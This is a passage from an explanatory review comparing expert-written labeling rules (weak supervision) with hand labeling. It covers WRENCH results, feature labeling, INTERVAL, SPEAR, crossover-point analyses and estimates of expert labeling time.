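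Rule writing also takes rarer skills than labeling, because it requires programming as well as knowledge of the subject. This argument is strong for scarce experts, since few doctors or lawyers write code. A programmer can help, but then the project again needs a knowledge engineer to interview the expert.

According to Ngai and Yarowsky, the results of rule writing vary more from person to person than the results of hand labeling. The wide spread of scores in the Snorkel study supports this claim. The noun phrase experiments are less clear, because the labelers' own scores on the test sentences were nine points apart, while the scores of Brill and Ngai's rule writers were eight points apart.

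Finally, labels gain value as learning algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can learn more from the same labels. For example, researchers were still training new kinds of models on the contract labels of Lippi and colleagues seven years later. When rules are the final product, they improve only when a person revises them. If the rules instead label data for an end model, a better end model can improve the result with no change to the rules, though it also learns the rules' mistakes.

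### What the noun phrase experiment leaves open

Ngai and Yarowsky treated the rules in their Johns Hopkins experiments as the finished system. They did not use the rules to label a large collection and then train a model on the result, which is the step that advocates of rules rely on. Such a model might have closed some of the gap.

The subjects were students doing a task that any fluent reader can learn in 15 minutes. Labeling took only 20 seconds per sentence, and it was also quick in the Snorkel study. The experiment therefore shows that labeling can beat writing rules when each judgment is quick, but it provides little evidence about tasks where each judgment is slow.

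Its labelers also used active learning, which the seven-hour baseline in the Snorkel study did not. Active learning and the change of task may each explain part of the difference between the two results.

### Rule-based methods need hand labels too

More than twenty years later, Zhu and colleagues tested the newer approach, in which rules label the data and a model learns from those labels. They started from the fact that researchers who published rule-based methods had used thousands of correct labels without counting the work of producing them. These labels formed a *validation set*, a collection of examples kept out of training and used to choose a model's settings, including when to stop training.

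Zhu and colleagues used eight English-language datasets from the WRENCH benchmark. The last column below gives the score of the rules alone, combined by majority vote, as accuracy for the first six tasks and F1 for the last two.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Rules | Weakly labeled examples | Hand-labeled validation examples | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Topic of a news article | 4 | 9 | 96,000 | 12,000 | 81.2 |
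| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | 2 | 5 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 73.9 |
| Yelp | Positive or negative business review | 2 | 8 | 30,400 | 3,800 | 73.3 |
| TREC | Kind of answer a question calls for | 6 | 68 | 4,965 | 500 | 62.6 |
| SemEval | Relation between two things in a sentence | 9 | 164 | 1,749 | 178 | 77.3 |
| ChemProt | Relation between a chemical and a protein | 10 | 26 | 12,861 | 1,607 | 55.1 |
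| CoNLL-03 | Names in news text | 4 | 16 | 14,041 | 3,250 | 60.4 |
| OntoNotes | Names in several kinds of text | 18 | 17 | 115,812 | 5,000 | 58.9 |

They tested five ways of training on weak labels, all starting from the same language model, RoBERTa-base. The simplest was plain fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Some of the others gave suspicious labels less weight or tried to correct them, and some retrained the model on its own more confident predictions.

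When Zhu and colleagues ignored the rules and trained directly on the full validation sets, the resulting model beat every rule-based method in all but one case.

They then asked whether the rule-based methods could do without hand labels. The measure was the relative gain over the rules alone,

G = (P_method − P_rules) / P_rules,

so a model that scores 84 where the rules score 80 has a gain of 5%. With a hand-labeled validation set, all the methods had a clear gain. When the rules labeled the validation set as well, the gain almost disappeared, and the chosen settings were no better than random ones.

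A plausible explanation is that a model that has already read a great deal of text is more accurate than the weak labels early in training, because it tends to learn general patterns of language before the quirks of the rules. If training continues, it learns the quirks as well, so training has to stop in time, and hand labels show when. Models that had read only one million or ten million words beforehand fitted the weak labels more closely than the correct ones throughout training.

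### Ten labels per class

The methods need few hand labels for this purpose. They improved little beyond about 30 labels per class, or about 200 sentences in name-finding tasks. So a supporter of rules could reply that the benchmark's validation sets were much larger than necessary.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models directly on the same small number of hand labels. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the strongest rule-based methods, did better than direct training. With ten per class, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks. The two relation tasks often needed 10 to 20 per class. For finding names, 50 sentences were enough on CoNLL-03, but OntoNotes needed 400, about 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences that COSINE used.

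The ten-hour example assumes one minute per label and 30 minutes per rule. At those rates, 10 to 20 labels for each of ChemProt's ten classes would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, and its 26 rules would take 13 hours. The rates are invented, but if a label takes a minute, the rules would have to take less than eight minutes each to need less time than 20 labels per class.

According to the abstract of the published version, the advantages of the elaborate methods mostly disappear even with five clean labels per class. With that many hand labels, those methods could barely beat a simple two-stage procedure that trains on the weak labels first and then continues on the hand labels. But the simple procedure uses the rules too, so the result does not show that five hand labels per class can replace the rules.

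The stronger evidence against rules is that, with 50 hand labels per class (or 500 labeled sentences for finding names), the two-stage procedure improved on hand labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. At a minute per label, labeling 50 examples per class takes less than two hours for two classes (100 labels) and a little over eight hours for ten classes (500 labels).

Zhu and colleagues also varied how often the hand labels agreed with the weak ones. Performance was best at around 50% agreement and fell substantially above 70%. Hand labels help by correcting the rules' mistakes, so those that repeat the weak labels add little.

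They recommended that anyone who proposes a rule-based method state how the settings were chosen and how much hand-labeled data that took, report how many hand labels a model trained on them alone needs to reach the same score, and include the simple two-stage procedure as a baseline. They also repeated Ngai and Yarowsky's point that a rule writer has to know the subject and be able to program, and they suspected that labeling a modest number of examples may often be faster and cheaper than writing rules.

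### How far the result reaches

All eight datasets are in English, which has strong pretrained models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that rules may do better in languages without such models. They also noted that someone who already knows roughly how often the rules are wrong could choose some settings without hand labels.

Many of the rules were simple keyword searches, and some were poor. ChemProt's rules, which Zhang and colleagues later tightened, were right barely more than half the time, so they were easy for hand labels to beat. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark is partly a response to this problem. Better rules would take more hand labels to match, though how many more depends on the task.

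A count of labels per class also leaves out the time it takes to find rare cases. Where the classes were unequal, Zhu and colleagues drew the same total at random, so "ten per class" with two classes meant 20 random examples. In the contracts of Lippi and colleagues, 20 random clauses would include about two unfair ones. An expert who wanted ten would have to read about 116 clauses, which would take nearly two hours at a minute each. That is still less time than writing four rules. But for a clause type that appears once in 300 sentences, finding ten examples by random reading would take about 50 hours, and a search phrase that she could write in minutes might turn up most of them.

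## The case for dividing expert time between rules and labels

An expert who finds rare clauses with a search phrase and then labels the results is using both rules and labels. Some researchers think experts should usually combine the two and decide how much time to give each, because rules have diminishing returns. The first few rules cover the obvious clues, and Brill and Ngai's students gained little from the second half of their six hours. Once those clues are covered, an hour spent labeling examples that no rule settles may help more than another hour of writing rules.

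### Labeling words

The idea of dividing expert time between rules and labels began with feedback on words, which are smaller units than rules. *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) extended active learning so that people could give feedback on words as well as label documents. Researchers call this feature labeling because words are the features that a text classifier uses.

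Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, trained classifiers on labeled words without any labeled documents. Marking "puck" as a hockey word amounts to a one-word labeling rule, but they did not use it to label documents one by one. Instead, they required that the model assign about 90% of all the unlabeled documents containing "puck" to hockey. Training minimizes

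Σₖ D(p̂ₖ ‖ pₖ) + Σⱼ θⱼ² / 2σ²

where p̂ₖ is the expected split between the classes among documents that contain word k, pₖ is the split that the model currently predicts for them, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures the gap between the two. If the model sends only 60% of the "puck" documents to hockey, D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It falls to zero when the model reaches 90%. The second sum penalizes large weights θⱼ, with σ setting how heavily. It is therefore cheaper for the model to spread the weight over words that often appear alongside "puck", such as "goal", than to put it all on "puck". That is how the model learns from words that nobody labeled.

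They then timed three people, who each labeled 100 documents chosen by active learning and 100 words, for simple choices such as whether a message was about IBM or Mac computers. Labeling words was 3.7 times as fast on average and produced final models that were 1.0% more accurate. Raghavan and colleagues had earlier found that labeling words was five times as fast. For IBM against Mac, models reached 80% accuracy after one minute of labeling words and 77% after ten minutes of labeling documents.

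People were less precise at marking words than at labeling documents. About 95% of their document labels were correct, but only 62% of the words they marked were ones that a program with access to all the true labels would have marked. Druck and colleagues found the extra words moderately relevant, so marking them was not simply a mistake.

### Six minutes with words and documents

In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) let people switch between labeling documents and labeling words. His program, DUALIST, shows documents beside lists of candidate words, and users can also type in other words. If a user marks "inning" as a baseball word, the program adds 50 imaginary occurrences of it to the baseball documents and retrains within seconds.

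Five members of his research group used the program on three text collections, for six minutes at a time. The program recorded how long each action took:

| Action | Mean time | Number possible in six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Label a word that the program proposes | 3.2 s | 112 |
| Type in a new word | 5.9 s | 61 |
| Label a document | 10.8 s | 33 |

In 13 of the 15 trials, people trained better models by labeling both words and documents than by labeling documents alone. In one of the two exceptions, the user had labeled only four words. In the other, 71% of the user's word labels belonged to one class, which biased the model toward that class.

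People spent most of the first three minutes on words and then turned to documents. Settles suggested that they had run out of informative words. One of his simulations is consistent with this. On a collection of Reuters news articles, labeling extra words made the model worse, because the simulated labeler had to label 100 words and ended up marking "south" as a sign of a corporate acquisition. On the three other collections, 90 extra words helped much more than 100 extra documents.

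The five users were computer scientists, who may have guessed what kind of word would help a classifier. In *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, Settles and Zhu (2012) repeated the experiment with 171 crowd workers and replicated only part of the result. When the task was sorting messages about four scientific topics, people who could label words trained significantly better models after about four minutes. On film reviews, they did no better than people who labeled only documents.

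The benefit depended on how people used the program. Of the 55 who could type in their own words, 20 never did. On film reviews, those who typed in many words trained the best models, and each word was associated with a gain in accuracy of about 0.2 percentage points. Labeling the words that the program proposed had almost no measurable effect. People chose how to work, so the better labelers may have been the ones who typed in more words. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any system in which the expert only responds to proposals, including the best-known mixture of rules and labels.

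### How INTERVAL works

Karamanolakis and colleagues moved from single words to full labeling rules. Their system, INTERVAL, writes the rules itself, and the expert accepts or rejects them. It starts with 20 hand labels per class and no rules. After grouping the unlabeled documents into clusters of similar texts, it repeats these steps:

1. Train a label model on the rules so far, and an end model on the hand labels and weak labels together.
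2. Pick a document from a cluster on which the end model is unsure.
3. Ask the expert for its label.
4. Search for rules that match this document and give it the same label. A candidate must match at least 100 unlabeled documents, and be right on at least 75% of the hand-labeled documents it matches.
5. Show the expert the most precise candidate, which she accepts or rejects.
6. Add the new label, and the rule if she accepted it, and return to step 1.

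In practice the system handles ten documents before each retraining. The 75% threshold is only a rough filter, because a candidate may match just two or three of the hand-labeled documents. The expert therefore makes the final decision.

A rule can combine up to three conditions. Some conditions check for words, phrases or kinds of name. Others use a language model, RoBERTa, to fill in a blank. For example, if a restaurant review is followed by "Overall, the experience is" and a blank, RoBERTa might include "terrible" in its ten best guesses. A rule can then label the review negative, even if the customer wrote only that she had been three times and would not go back.

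In one example from a news collection, the system picked an article, correctly labeled "World", in which the Indian prime minister called the international environment favorable for his country's development. With the limit raised to five rules per article, three candidate rules passed the filter. The expert accepted one that matched articles containing "prime minister" and one that matched articles for which RoBERTa gave "politics" as the topic. She rejected one that matched articles containing "international", because the word also appears in business news.

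### Results with 100 questions

Karamanolakis and colleagues tested INTERVAL on six datasets, most of them also in the WRENCH benchmark tests described earlier. Each method below started from the same 20 hand labels per class. The expert then answered 100 questions, which produced 100 more labels with active learning and about 50 labels and 50 rules with INTERVAL. The scores are F1, averaged over the classes.

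| Dataset | Starting labels only | With expert-written rules | With 100 more labels | With 50 labels and 50 rules | All labels in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments (spam) | 79.8 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| Text messages (spam) | 82.5 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| IMDb film reviews | 61.6 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 70.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 87.5 |
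| TREC questions | 55.0 | 57.0 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| AG News | 58.8 | 75.9 | 71.4 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| Average | 68.0 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 82.8 | 88.0 |

Expert-written rules beat 100 extra labels on three datasets and lost on the other three. A mixture of the two beat either alone on all six. The budget leaves out the time experts spent writing the rules in the second column, of which there were only five for IMDb but 73 for the text messages.

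The exact proportions seem to matter little. The system can propose more than one rule per document, which shifts the budget toward rules. The divisions below assume that enough candidates always pass the filter, so the real share of rules was probably somewhat lower:

| Labels | Rules judged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 76.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 82.8 |
| 33 | 67 | 83.0 |
| 17 | 83 | 82.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 78.2 |

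Asking experts only for rules or only for labels lowers the average score by four to seven points compared with mixing the two. Mixtures from half rules to five-sixths rules have nearly the same average. On TREC, however, the score fell from 66.6 to 62.5 at the mixture with the most rules.

The mixture also did well with very few questions. With ten, it scored 76.2, the same as active learning scored with 100. With 250, the mixture scored 86.2 and active learning scored 79.9.

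It is harder to say how much of this lead comes from the expert's time. When the system kept every rule that passed its filter, without asking an expert, it already averaged 77.5. The automatic rule search and the unlabeled data therefore seem to account for 9.5 of the 14.8 points between the starting labels and the full mixture. A fairer test of the expert's time would let the computer keep its own rules and spend all 100 questions on labels. The comparison did not include that combination, so it is unclear whether judging rules is a better use of her time than labeling when the computer can write rules either way.

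### What a rule may cost

The results so far assume that judging a rule takes as long as labeling a document. Karamanolakis and colleagues also raised the price of a rule until the mixture did no better than active learning. If a label costs 1 and a rule costs r, one round costs 1 + r, and a budget of 100 pays for

n = 100 / (1 + r)

rounds, each with one label and at most one rule. The break-even price is the highest r at which those n labels and n rules still train a model at least as good as 100 labels do.

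Suppose the expert has 100 minutes and labels a document in one minute:

| Minutes to judge a rule | What 100 minutes buy | Where this price is the break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 labels and 50 rules | none (the mixture wins on all six) |
| 2 | 33 labels and 33 rules | TREC |
| 4 | 20 labels and 20 rules | YouTube, text messages, AG News |
| 5.2 | 16 labels and 16 rules | average of the six |
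| 8 | 11 labels and 11 rules | IMDb |
| 9 | 10 labels and 10 rules | Yelp |

At the average break-even point, 16 labels and 16 rules are as useful as 100 labels, so each rule replaces about five labels. In the ten-hour example, writing a rule took 30 minutes. At that rate, 100 minutes would be enough for three labels and three rules, and the mixture would very likely do worse than labels alone on every dataset. The mixture is worthwhile only if the computer writes the rules and the expert can judge them quickly.

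The break-even also leaves out the 40 to 120 labels, depending on the number of classes, that every method needs at the start. The system needs the same number again to decide when to stop training. At a minute per label, the expert spends between 80 and 240 minutes labeling before answering the first of the 100 questions.

### The simulated expert

A program simulated the expert in these experiments. It supplied the true label of each document and accepted a rule if the rule was right often enough on all the unlabeled documents it matched. It checked this using the true labels of the whole collection, and a real expert who had those labels would not need the rules. Karamanolakis and colleagues acknowledge the simulation and say that a definitive test with real experts would have been too expensive.

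A real expert would see the rule and one document that it matches, and would have to guess how well it does on the rest. That is easy for a rule about the phrase "prime minister", but harder for a rule about the word a language model would use to fill in a blank, because her knowledge of politics does not tell her what RoBERTa will predict. If she instead read ten of the matching documents at a minute each, the rule would take longer than the break-even time on all six datasets.

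The studies with real people give some reason to expect worse results. The three people timed by Druck and colleagues accepted many words that an all-knowing program would have rejected. Among the crowd workers in Settles and Zhu's study, answering proposals had little effect, and gains were associated with knowledge that people volunteered. INTERVAL as tested doesn't let experts volunteer rules or edit proposed ones, though its designers suggest editing as a future improvement.

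The end model was also fairly weak. Trained on all of the nearly 96,000 AG News labels, it scored 80.7. Zhu and colleagues found that a majority vote of nine simple rules reached 81.2% accuracy on the same dataset. The two measures are not identical, but a model trained on that many correct labels should do much better than nine rules. A stronger end model might need fewer labels to reach a given score, and judging a rule would then have to take less expert time to be worthwhile.

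### Training on rules and labels together

Someone who has both rules and a few hand labels still has to combine them in training. INTERVAL does this by adding up two penalties:

loss = (loss on hand-labeled examples) + λ × (loss on weakly labeled examples)

The number λ sets how much the weak labels count.

Maheshwari, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Data Programming with Subset Selection*, found that this simple method may gain very little. They propose a more elaborate one, SPEAR, which trains two models together. One takes the example itself as input, and the other combines the rules' votes. Training penalizes both models for errors on the hand-labeled data and for disagreeing with each other on the unlabeled data. The hand labels can then show which rules to trust.

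The table gives the score with hand labels alone (accuracy for YouTube and the census, F1 for the rest) and how much each way of adding the rules changed it.

| Task | Hand labels | Rules | Labels alone | Adding majority-vote labels | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in YouTube comments | 100 | 10 | 90.7 | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Spam in text messages | 69 | 73 | 90.0 | −0.3 | +3.4 |
| Tagging words in restaurant queries | 1,842 | 15 | 74.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
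| Film genre from plot summaries | 284 | 25 | 72.2 | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| Income from census records | 83 | 83 | 78.3 | −0.9 | +3.7 |
| Radar signals | 73 | 64 | 92.7 | +0.4 | +5.4 |
| Suspicious firms in audits | 162 | 52 | 87.3 | −1.4 | +4.3 |

The largest gain came in a second version of the audit task, in which only 10% of the labeled firms were suspicious. Labels alone scored 24.7, and SPEAR added 44 points. Simply adding the majority-vote labels lowered the labels-only score. SPEAR's gain suggests that rules help most when a small labeled set contains few examples of the class that matters, as a random sample of contract clauses would.

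SPEAR also gains from choosing carefully which examples to label. Suppose one rule marks any YouTube comment with a web link as spam, and another marks any comment under five words as legitimate. A comment that consists only of a link matches both rules, and a longer comment about the song may match neither. Hand labels for these two comments give the model new information, whereas a label for "I love this song" only repeats the second rule's label.

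Maheshwari and colleagues automated this choice. They first kept the examples on which the model was least certain, five times as many as the expert would label. From these they picked the set S that maximizes

f(S) = Σ_y Σ_{i ∈ U_y} max_{j ∈ S ∩ U_y} σᵢⱼ

U_y is the group of examples that the rules assign to class y, and σᵢⱼ is the similarity between examples i and j. The sum is high when every example has a similar one in S from the same group, so the expert's labels cover the full range of doubtful cases. Choosing examples this way beat choosing the same number at random on every task, by 7.7 points on the census records and 5.8 on the restaurant queries. This result fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that hand labels add little when they repeat the weak labels.

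These comparisons leave out the time spent writing rules. At the rates in the ten-hour example, the ten rules for YouTube comments would take 300 minutes to write, enough to label 300 more comments. The 3.7-point gain is measured against training on the original 100 labels alone. The labels-only model was also just a two-layer neural network. Zhu and colleagues found that rules added very little on most of their datasets when they used a pretrained language model and the same number of hand labels per class.

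## How many hand labels a set of rules is worth

The crossover point is the number of hand labels at which hand labels alone match the rules. Zhu and colleagues found that rules added very little with a pretrained language model and a few dozen hand labels per class. Zhang and colleagues later found tasks on which a thousand hand labels did not match the rules.

### Reading the crossover off two curves

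To find the crossover point, researchers train a model on increasing numbers of hand labels and plot its score each time. They then do the same with weak labels added. The crossover point is where the two curves meet. They start far apart because ten hand labels give a model little to learn from.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, measured both curves on three kinds of medical image. Their weak labels came from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to written descriptions, and not from rules that an expert wrote. The comparison works the same way. In one task the model had to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contained cancer, and BiomedCLIP was right about 72.8% of the patches. The scores are AUC, in percent:

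| Hand labels | Hand labels alone | With 50,000 weak labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.9 | 84.6 |
| 20 | 66.2 | 85.1 |
| 50 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| 100 | 86.8 | 85.1 |
| 500 | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| 1,000 | 93.6 | 85.7 |
| 5,000 | 97.0 | 87.4 |

The curves cross between 50 and 100 hand labels. Beyond that, the weak labels make the model worse.

Xu and colleagues also derive a formula for the crossover. Suppose that a model trained on n hand labels has an error of αn^(−β) + ε. Here ε is the error that no model can avoid, α sets how far above that floor the model starts, and β sets how fast it learns. A model trained on a huge number of weak labels stops improving at δ + ε, where δ comes from the weak labels' systematic errors. The two are equal at

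n* = (α / δ)^(1/β)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the crossover is 100 labels. Better rules that halve δ raise it to 400. With the original rules, an end model that learns faster (β = 0.75) lowers it to about 22. Because the crossover depends on both the rules and the end model, a figure from one project may not apply to another that uses a different model.

On the other two tasks, the crossover came at 20 to 50 hand labels for sorting skin lesions into eight diagnoses and at 250 to 500 for finding 14 conditions on chest X-rays. These figures are averages over classes, and the X-ray classes varied widely. For consolidation, a sign of lung disease, weak labels stopped helping only at 5,000 hand labels, and for pneumonia they still helped at 5,000. For "no finding", which covers more than half the X-rays, they hurt even at 50.

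The crossover also depends on how well a model trained on hand labels alone performs. In the main skin lesion experiment, weak labels lowered the score by 5.1 points with 100 hand labels. In a later test with the paper's standard prompt, also with 100 hand labels, weak labels raised the score by 5.3 points. The model trained on hand labels alone apparently scored only about 53 in that test, compared with 66 in the main experiment.

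### The older test tasks and the harder ones

Zhang and colleagues plotted the two curves for text, using rules that people had written. Their model that used the rules was trained first on weak labels and then on hand labels.

Zhang and colleagues began with six of Zhu and colleagues' eight WRENCH tasks, leaving out the two on finding names. On four of the six, the crossover came at fewer than 200 hand labels, which confirms Zhu and colleagues' finding. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that the older tasks were often a poor test of rules, so they assembled harder ones with many classes, classes of unequal size or specialist content.

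| Task | Classes | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the six older tasks | 2 to 10 | under 200 labels |
| Product reviews | 31 | beyond 1,000 labels |
| Bank customers' queries | 77 | beyond 1,000 labels |
| Unfair contract clauses | 9 | not reached with the labels available |

On the contract clauses, where a law graduate student wrote the rules, the model with rules stayed ahead throughout. The size of its lead is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues put it at about 5% in their text, but the F1 scores in one of their results tables, 58.2 and 34.7, are much further apart.

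The two papers disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because part of the difference between the old tasks and the new ones is the number of classes. Two hundred labels give 100 per class when a film review is positive or negative. A thousand labels give about 32 for each of the 31 review classes and only 13 for each of the 77 types of bank query. Zhu and colleagues often needed 10 to 20 labels per class to beat a strong rule-based method on tasks with nine or ten classes. At that rate the banking task would need 770 to 1,540 labels, so a crossover beyond 1,000 is unsurprising.

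The quality of the rules matters too, because experts can get more out of the same unlabeled data by stating their knowledge better. After Zhang and colleagues tightened the rules for chemicals and proteins, the crossover on that task came at a significantly larger number of hand labels. Xu and colleagues also improved their results by rewording the instructions to BiomedCLIP. With a two-word name for each class, the weak labels lowered the skin lesion score by 5.4 points at 100 hand labels, but with a description of what dermatologists look for, they raised it by 12 points.

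### How many labels the rules replace

Zhang and colleagues gave the model with rules and the comparison model the same number of hand labels. At a crossover of 1,000 labels, both models have used 1,000 hand labels and reached the same score. The rules have saved no labels at that point, so the crossover does not mean that they replace 1,000 labels.

The number of labels saved is the horizontal distance between the curves at some earlier point. On the banking task, 250 hand labels plus the rules scored 75.2, the same as 500 hand labels alone, so the rules replaced 250 labels at that score. If a label takes a minute, that is a little over four hours of work. An expert would have had to write each of the task's 209 rules in about 72 seconds to take the same amount of time.

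That is hardly possible if each rule needs thought and testing, though a rule that looks for "lost card" might come close. The rules may also save more at other points on the curve. But the example shows that rules can be a poor use of an expert's day even when a crossover beyond 1,000 hand labels makes them look like a clear win. The crossover is best read as an upper limit on how many hand labels the rules can replace, and they may replace far fewer.

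Zhang and colleagues did not record how long the rules took to write, so a full comparison in hours is impossible for their tasks.

### How long an expert takes over one label

Published times for a single judgment vary more than a hundredfold. *Cheap Learning* lists text length, the number of classes and task complexity as reasons. In its two test collections, film reviews are on average over three times as long as Wikipedia comments.

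*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) gives one of the faster estimates, describing hundreds to thousands of yes-or-no labels as a few hours' work for an in-house team. Legal judgments can also be quick if the question is narrow. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots on Chinese civil cases, two people with master's degrees in law each spent 15 hours judging whether 800 requests for advice contained enough information. Drafting a model request took them at least five times as long as judging one. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, estimated that an expert could check or revise 80 items in two and a half hours.

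Experts label much more slowly when they have to justify their judgments. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (Menzies and Lustosa, 2024) puts careful expert labeling at 10 to 20 labels an hour, citing several studies. In one, people working with an interactive tool produced 15 to 20 labels an hour. In another, a panel needed three three-hour sessions to label 60 software projects, which is under seven an hour, so even 10 an hour may be optimistic.

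The annotators for *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) took even longer, 15 to 20 minutes per item, to answer a set of questions about two summaries of a medical study. The slowest example is in *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025), where annotators mapped how the evidence in a case supports the facts to be proved.

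| Judgment | Time each | Time for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a news sentence describe a married couple? | 10 s | 2.8 h |
| Is a request for legal advice complete? | 1 min 8 s | 19 h |
| Is a chest X-ray abnormal? | 1 min 38 s | 27 h |
| Is an answer to a legal question right? | 1 min 53 s | 31 h |
| Careful judgment with a justification | 3 to 6 min | 50 to 100 h |
| Is there bleeding on a head CT scan? | 6 min 38 s | 111 h |
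| How good are two summaries of a medical study? | 15 to 20 min | 250 to 333 h |
| How does the evidence in a case fit together? | 55 min, plus 20 min to verify | 1,250 h |

These times are for one reader, but specialist projects often use several because experts disagree. The three annotators of the medical summaries had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so they still disagreed on some answers despite the long reading time. For *ACORD* (2025), a collection for finding contract clauses, a student and two experienced attorneys each rated every item, and three to six lawyers reviewed the disagreements. With that process, a label that takes one reader a minute takes at least three minutes in total, two of them from attorneys.

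Labelers may also need training. Law students trained for 70 to 100 hours before they labeled contracts for *CUAD* (2021) or merger agreements for *MAUD* (2023), about ten times as long as the day of instruction in the Snorkel user study. An experienced lawyer would need less training, but the projects used students because they had more time, and lawyers taught them and checked their work. On *MAUD*, the reviewing lawyers agreed with about 80% of the students' labels. A project that trains students uses its experts' time for teaching and review instead of for labeling or writing rules.

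### From labels to hours

Suppose that labels alone need N examples to match a model trained on rules, and that a label takes the expert t hours. Rules save expert time when

learning + development set + writing + checking < N × t

with every term on the left in hours. If the end model also trains on hand labels of its own, the time for those belongs on the left too. A validation set for choosing the model's settings costs the same either way and cancels out.

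For N = 1,000, the right side is about 2.8 hours at ten seconds per label, 17 hours at one minute per label and 67 hours at 15 labels an hour. The table below assumes a development set of 250 examples, as for the product reviews, and a check sample of another 250 (an invented figure). It also assumes that each rule takes 30 minutes to write, as in the ten-hour example.

| Time per label | Hours for 1,000 labels | Hours left after the 500 labels | Rules she can write | Rules, if she first needs seven hours of training |
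|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2 | none |
| 1 min | 16.7 | 8.3 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 min | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66 | 52 |

Most of the Snorkel tasks needed between 11 and 33 rules. On these assumptions, rules are far from worthwhile for the married-couples task. They roughly break even at one minute per label for someone who already knows how to write them, and save a good deal of time at four minutes per label.

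Slower labeling favors rules only up to a point, because the development set and the check sample also take longer to label. As the time per label, t, grows, the time spent on learning and writing matters less, and rules save time only if they replace more labels than they require. On four of the older tasks, the crossover is under 200 labels, so a development set of 250 examples requires more labels than the rules replace, however long each one takes. With only the law student's 24 examples, rules could still save time.

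Dunnmon and colleagues report enough detail about the head CT scans to apply the formula to a real project. A radiology fellow wrote seven rules, with several hours of help from a computer science student. Clinicians generally spent less than eight hours on a task. They also labeled 170 scans as a development set, which would take almost 19 hours at the published reading time. Even if the eight hours include none of that labeling, the left side of the formula is under 27 hours.

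On the right side, the model trained on rules did at least as well as one trained on 400 hand-labeled scans, which would take about 44 hours to read. Its performance was not significantly different from that of a model trained on 4,000 scans, which would take about 440 hours. So the rules saved at least 17 hours and possibly more than 400. However, the fellow could write them so easily only because radiologists had already described every scan in a report.

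The number of months a project takes can matter as much as the total hours of expert time. Menzies and Lustosa note that experts are often available for only a few hours a month, and they plan for 40 to 80 careful labels in that time. At that pace, 1,000 labels would take one to two years, while eight hours of rule writing might fit into two months. To reduce the number of labels needed, they use a program that chooses which example to show the expert next. In 31 simulated case studies, mostly about configuring software, it built useful models from as few as 12 to 30 labels. Those tasks involve finding a good option among many, which is easier than labeling every option correctly.

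### Which tasks favor which side

Having many classes favors rules less than the crossover points suggest, because more classes require more rules as well as more labels. The banking task took 209 rules for 77 classes, or nearly three per class, whereas five were enough for the film reviews. At 30 minutes a rule, the banking rules would take about 81 minutes per class. Labeling 13 examples per class at a minute each takes 13 minutes. The crossover lies somewhere beyond 13 labels per class, but it would have to be at about 81 for the rules to save time.

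Rare classes are a better reason to write rules. A random sample of contract sentences contains almost no arbitration clauses, while a rule that looks for "arbitration" takes the same time to write whether the clause is common or rare. This may be why hand labels never overtook the law student's rules. But hand labelers can search too, and the labeling procedure for *CUAD* included a keyword search. A fair test of rules on rare classes would compare them with hand labels on examples found by searching.

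Slow labeling is a reason to write rules only if the expert can say what she is looking for. The legal reasoning task took 55 minutes per case because it required working through each one, and it is hard to imagine a search phrase that could do the same. The labels that take longest may often be the ones for which no rule exists.

Reuse also makes rules more worthwhile, because the expert spends time on learning and writing only once. Zhang and colleagues applied rules written for English to other languages using translation. But if the texts are translations of each other, hand labels carry over just as well, since an unfair clause is still unfair when translated into Japanese. Rules gain an advantage when the new collection contains new documents.

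For short texts with a few common classes, hand labels are the safer choice. The expert needs perhaps 100 or 200 of them, can start without learning anything new, and can still use the labels if she later writes rules.

She can also wait for some evidence before deciding whether to use weak labels. Xu and colleagues suggest training one model on the hand labels collected so far and another almost entirely on weak labels, then comparing them on held-out hand labels. If the model trained on weak labels does better, the project should use them, and otherwise the next hours should go to hand labeling. The comparison predicted the right choice in 39 of 42 cases, but with only 10 or 20 hand labels the answer sometimes changed between training runs. Someone has to write rules before they can be tested this way, so starting with a handful would limit the time lost.

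### Whether stronger models move the crossover

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark used BERT-type end models, which are small by current standards. A model that learns more from each example needs fewer hand labels to outperform the same rules, so the benchmark's figures above 1,000 labels may be too high for a project starting now.

Model size alone does not seem to have this effect. Xu and colleagues compared image models with between 8 million and 89 million parameters on the tissue patches. Four of them, including the smallest and the largest, crossed over at 100 hand labels. All four had learned from ordinary photographs, so the largest may have learned no more about lymph nodes than the smallest. The best score with weak labels was also similar for all six models tested, between 84.1 and 86.5.

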